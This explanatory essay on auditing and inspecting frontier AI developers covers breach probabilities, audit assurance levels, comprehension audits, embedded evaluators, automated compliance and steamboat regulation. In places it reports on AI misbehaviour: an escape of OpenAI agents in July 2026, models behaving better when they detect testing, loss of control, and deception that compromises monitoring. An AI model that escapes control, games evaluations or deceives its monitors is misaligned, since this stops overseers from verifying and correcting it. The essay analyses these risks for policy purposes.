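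Outbreaks of an infectious disease shrink once the immune share of the population passes a threshold. Suppose each case infects five others when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case infects 5 × (1 − v) others. That number falls below 1, and outbreaks shrink, once v exceeds 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent. At 70 percent immunity, each case infects 1.5 others, so ten cases lead to 15 more, then 22 or 23, and the outbreak keeps growing for some time. At 85 percent, each case infects 0.75 others, and an outbreak that starts with ten cases dies out after about 40 in total.

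In a gassy mine, one open lamp can kill everyone, so the relevant measure is the probability that everyone follows the rule. If six AI developers each have a 95 percent chance of complying, independently, the chance that all six comply is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. If a hundred actors each have a 99 percent chance of complying, again independently, the chance that all of them comply is about 37 percent. For a 99 percent chance that all six developers comply, each would need about a 99.8 percent chance of complying.

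Developers probably don't fail independently. A race to release new models, or a flaw in software they all use, could make them fail together. If their failures always coincided, there would be a breach 5 percent of the time instead of 26 percent, but it would involve all six developers.

A breach also doesn't always lead to disaster, just as most open lamps never met an explosive mixture. If one breach in a hundred caused serious harm, the chance of such harm from the six developers combined would be about 0.3 percent, and halving their breaches would roughly halve that risk. So inspection can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent every breach and a single breach could be catastrophic. But the remaining risk recurs with every new model and grows with the number of developers.

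Much of the harm from everyday AI use is the sum of separate harms, so a recruiter who catches half of a system's errors helps those applicants whatever other recruiters do. Malicious software that spreads between computers is more like a disease. An AI agent that can copy itself between systems might be too, since its spread would depend on how many systems were secure. The lamp is a better comparison for the theft of a dangerous model, or for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because that person needs only one model that will help. Loss of control is harder to classify. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, but a more capable model might do far more damage.

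### Why frontier AI might be easier to inspect

The laws for frontier developers bind only a few companies, whereas Gujarat's pollution board had thousands of plants to oversee. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from about 2023, notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. Training a leading model also takes a lot of computing power, which is expensive and easy to track. The essay argues that governments could stop AI development altogether, which is much more drastic than inspecting it, but the same features would help inspectors find the right sites.

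The essay's historical examples are mixed. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. But the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing biological weapons and went on developing them. A biological laboratory is presumably easier to hide than a reactor, so the comparison favours inspecting AI only while dangerous models need large data centres. AI Impacts concedes that more efficient algorithms could remove that need.

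AI development also leaves digital records, which can include logs of which model ran on which machines and who approved its release. An auditor can rerun an old test if the developer has kept the model. Bodkin and colleagues add that people running a secret project inside a company would struggle to get enough computing power without managers tracking what it was for. This tracking would help expose rogue employees, but not managers who wanted to hide something themselves.

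### What auditors could detect

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out how outside auditors could use such records. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a misleading picture of its developer. The developer may use riskier versions internally than the one audited. It may relax a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. It may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could steal them and run the model without the public safeguards.

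They propose four levels of assurance, meaning degrees of confidence in an auditor's conclusions. Their January 2026 estimates of cost and readiness are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the developer's interface and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
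| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the models' inner workings, internal records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, lasting concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
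| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

An auditor at level 1 takes most of what the company says on trust, so the audit is better evidence that the company has adopted safety measures than that it practises them. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, a form of back-check, and confirms that customers are using the audited model. Auditors would be likely to discover a large undisclosed training run only at level 3.

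Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. These levels can catch carelessness, which may well be the most common problem, but they are weak against a developer that deliberately hides a model. That weakness matters most if a single breach could be catastrophic.

The cost of auditing is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since even several million dollars a year is little to a company with billions in revenue. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because auditors would see trade secrets that a rival or a foreign government might want to steal. Proposed remedies include secure testing environments and having auditors work on the company's premises.

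Another danger is that a certificate stays in force after the facts it was based on have changed. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version and the safeguards in place, and downgrading the finding when those conditions change. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

### Who pays the auditor

Philanthropists and the developers themselves fund most of today's evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. They would also require a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a developer, and require audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client.

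The last rule is hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its yearly fees. A firm that audited six developers for equal fees and had no other business would get about 17 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

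None of these safeguards stops a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor next year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want urgent research into other sources of payment, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. They insist on outside payment only from level 3 upwards. In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them, which is a reason to introduce outside payment sooner. An insurer would want an accurate audit of any harm it might have to pay for, but the worst AI catastrophes could cost more than any insurer could pay.

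Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could expect to carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. They nonetheless acknowledge that the field is small, estimating that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating frontier AI safety at the end of 2025.

### Testing whether staff understand their own work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of inspection, the comprehension audit, which tests people instead of models. An auditor picks a piece of research or engineering, studies it, and calls in the staff responsible at short notice, so they have little time to cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the staff explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail, without asking an AI system for the answers. Each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it. Nobody has to explain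 why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers in general cannot do that yet.

If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the auditors confirm the gap is closed. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected versions. These consequences fall on the organisation, and individuals are not supposed to suffer for a bad result.

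Auditors would check only a sample. If a share f of the work would fail and auditors choose n pieces at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. By the same formula, a 1 percent failure rate would require 459. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding one dangerous exception. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors look for warning signs, such as code that hardly anyone had reviewed.

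There is some evidence that people are reviewing code less closely. In public AI projects from 224 organisations, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026. Yet the share of changes that received any review stayed at about 80 percent where there was no sign of AI use, so checking only whether reviews took place would not have revealed the decline. Comments may have fallen for other reasons, such as fewer obvious mistakes in the code, and work inside the leading companies may differ.

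No developer has yet tried a comprehension audit. Even a good one would not ensure compliance, because an engineer can fully understand a safeguard and still switch it off to meet a deadline.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Having an evaluator there every day could solve an old problem with inspection, which is that staff can appear compliant during a one-day visit. An embedded evaluator also has time to learn which records to ask for.

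But evaluators who work beside the same people for months may become reluctant to report them. The United States faced a similar problem after the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 introduced continuous federal inspection of meat plants. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, recounts that the largest packers opposed inspection until the public lost trust in their meat, then supported it on condition that taxpayers covered the cost. Inspectors worked closely with the companies, which created a persistent risk that they would come to serve the industry's interests. Rotating evaluators would help, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend it for their own auditors.

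The meat inspectors had a legal right to be there, but an AI company that invites an evaluator can presumably withdraw the invitation. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has called for something closer to the American system for certifying aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Under such a law, a developer could not escape a bad result by ending the evaluator's contract.

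### What could defeat the auditors

One reason to doubt that inspection can secure AI safety measures is the lack of agreed standards. Brundage and colleagues say that AI companies often make claims too vague to verify and set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high, so even an honest auditor has little to check.

Auditors also depend on developers for access. An evaluator who publishes a damaging finding may not get to see the next model, which creates pressure to soften conclusions even when the developer isn't paying for the evaluation. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that without deeper access, outside evaluators and governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but its warning is consistent with the limits of level 1. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should conclude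 unfavourably when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would work only if regulators or customers cared about the conclusion.

Competition gives every developer a reason to resist audits, because a company that pauses after failing one loses time to rivals. Bodkin and colleagues expect pressure to weaken their audits gradually. A law that binds all competitors would ease this pressure, but only within its territory. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, and data and export rules in China and the United States can keep foreign auditors out.

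Openly released models pose a more basic problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can remove its safeguards, and no inspector can recall the copies. The number of actors who must behave well rises from a handful to thousands, so the calculation for a hundred actors looks optimistic. Auditors can still examine a model before its release if they test what it could do after hostile changes. OpenAI did some of this for its open model gpt-oss, studying whether further training could make it more dangerous and asking outside experts to criticise the assessment.

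Bodkin and colleagues accept that their audits do not address open models, but argue that automated AI research is a larger and more immediate threat inside the leading companies, which have the best models, the most computing power and the most data. This argument is reasonable for automated AI research but weaker for biological weapons, where a model somewhat behind the frontier could already be dangerous.

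A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

### Letting software do the complying

Some researchers hope to make compliance so cheap that few companies would bother to evade it. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to run safety tests, compile reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They propose "automatability triggers", clauses that delay a new rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. These triggers would reduce the risks of regulating too early and of favouring large companies over small ones that cannot afford compliance staff.

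In the expected-penalty model, automation lowers the cost of complying, but mainly the cost of paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish this from the cost of changing the product, and accept that regulation may stay expensive after much of the work is automated. An AI system can write up a failed safety test in seconds, but the developer still has to delay the release. The trigger may also come too late, because a danger may arrive before anyone has automated the precautions against it. Companies that would rather avoid the rule would have little reason to automate them quickly.

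Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that AI systems now change too quickly for human inspectors, who may finish a report on a version that no longer exists. They propose building compliance into the AI system itself. A program called the Inspector continuously checks the system against the law and alerts a second program, the Mechanic, when it finds a fault. The Mechanic might then remove bad training data or retrain a model, and the cycle repeats until the system passes the Inspector's check.

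This is a design for future research, and Marino and Lane acknowledge its weaknesses. They worry most that an Inspector could pass a system that breaks the law. This could happen if the Inspector lacked a relevant fact, if it used outdated information, or if an outside supplier misdescribed its training data. Checking such data without direct access is still an unsolved problem.

If the check is repeated until the system passes, a faulty system can pass by luck, as a dirty car could in Mexico City when drivers were able to keep retesting it. Suppose the Inspector has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving each failed repair, and its errors are independent. After 20 failed repairs, there is a 64 percent chance that it has approved at least one. An independent check whose results the Mechanic never sees would help catch these wrongly approved systems.

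Building a safeguard into a product can still work very well, as the igniter inside a miner's lamp did. The same approach suits AI services that run on the developer's own computers, where users cannot reach the safeguard. It is much less effective for an openly released model, because users can edit the model.

### Three steamboat laws in 33 years

A common reply to sceptics is that safety regimes often start out weak and improve with experience. American steamboat regulation is a test of this claim, because Congress passed a law in 1838 and had to replace it twice. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes what went wrong each time.

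In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. About 150 people were reported dead or missing. That July, Congress required steamboats to obtain a licence from inspectors whom local federal judges appointed. The inspectors could have no financial interest in building steamboats, but most people who understood boilers worked in the trade, so judges struggled to find anyone both independent and qualified. Qualified and independent AI auditors are hard to find for the same reason, since many experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. The Act was also vague. For example, it required "suitable" lifeboats but left each inspector to decide what that meant.

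In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was racing a rival on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. It was wrecked, and at least 70 people died. The article infers that the boat had a licence, which would mean an inspector had considered two lifeboats enough. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later. It specified boiler materials, required a water-pressure test, set the number of lifeboats and introduced licences for pilots and engineers. But local officials still did the inspections, and the Act did not ban racing.

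The steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865 with more than 2,400 people aboard, far more than it was designed to carry. Probably more than 1,700 died. A boilermaker had at first refused to patch the boiler without more extensive repairs, but gave in to pressure from the crew. In 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service, set uniform qualifications for inspectors and let them limit passenger numbers.

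Congress therefore did fix particular faults in the law, and the modern Coast Guard still does the work of the 1871 service. It is less certain whether these fixes saved lives. The article claims that the 1852 Act undoubtedly made steamboats safer, but it gives no accident rates, and the only source it cites there is a book from 1846, before the Act passed. It also observes that steamboat safety needed no major reform after 1871, but that could be partly because passengers moved to the railways.

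The more serious doubt is whether legislators can correct safety laws quickly enough to keep up with AI. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress took 14 years to correct its first steamboat law and another 19 to correct its second. American states have moved faster on AI. Illinois added compulsory audits to California's approach within ten months, but those audits do not begin until 2028.

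Each steamboat law also followed a disaster that the country could survive. If the first major AI failure were far larger, lawmakers might have no chance to learn from it. They could learn from near misses with much less harm, but only if developers detect and report them.

### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Part of the dispute is about how often a breach causes serious harm. Ordinary inspection and steady improvement may be enough if one loss of control in 10,000 is catastrophic, but if the rate is one in 100, even 95 percent compliance leaves a large risk. A full record of escapes and near misses would narrow the range of estimates, though it could not establish the rate for models more capable than any yet built.

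The two sides also disagree about whether auditors could find a model that a company wanted to hide. To test this, a developer could agree to conceal a training run, with only a few senior people aware of it, and researchers could see whether the auditors found it. Brundage and colleagues want early trials of the higher audit levels, and include deliberate attacks on the verification system at level 4. A high detection rate in such trials would be much better evidence that auditors can find hidden models than a description of their access.

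The best evidence of auditors' independence would be an auditor publishing a seriously damaging finding and still getting access to the developer's next model. One example would prove little, but a regular pattern would answer much of the sceptics' argument that auditors are under pressure. If auditors who criticised a developer kept losing access, promises of independence would mean little.

Optimists and sceptics also disagree about how computing costs and open models will develop. Inspecting a few companies can work as long as the most dangerous abilities require enormous data centres and the model weights stay secure. If openly released models gain the same abilities within months, auditors will have only those months to find the danger and help others prepare.
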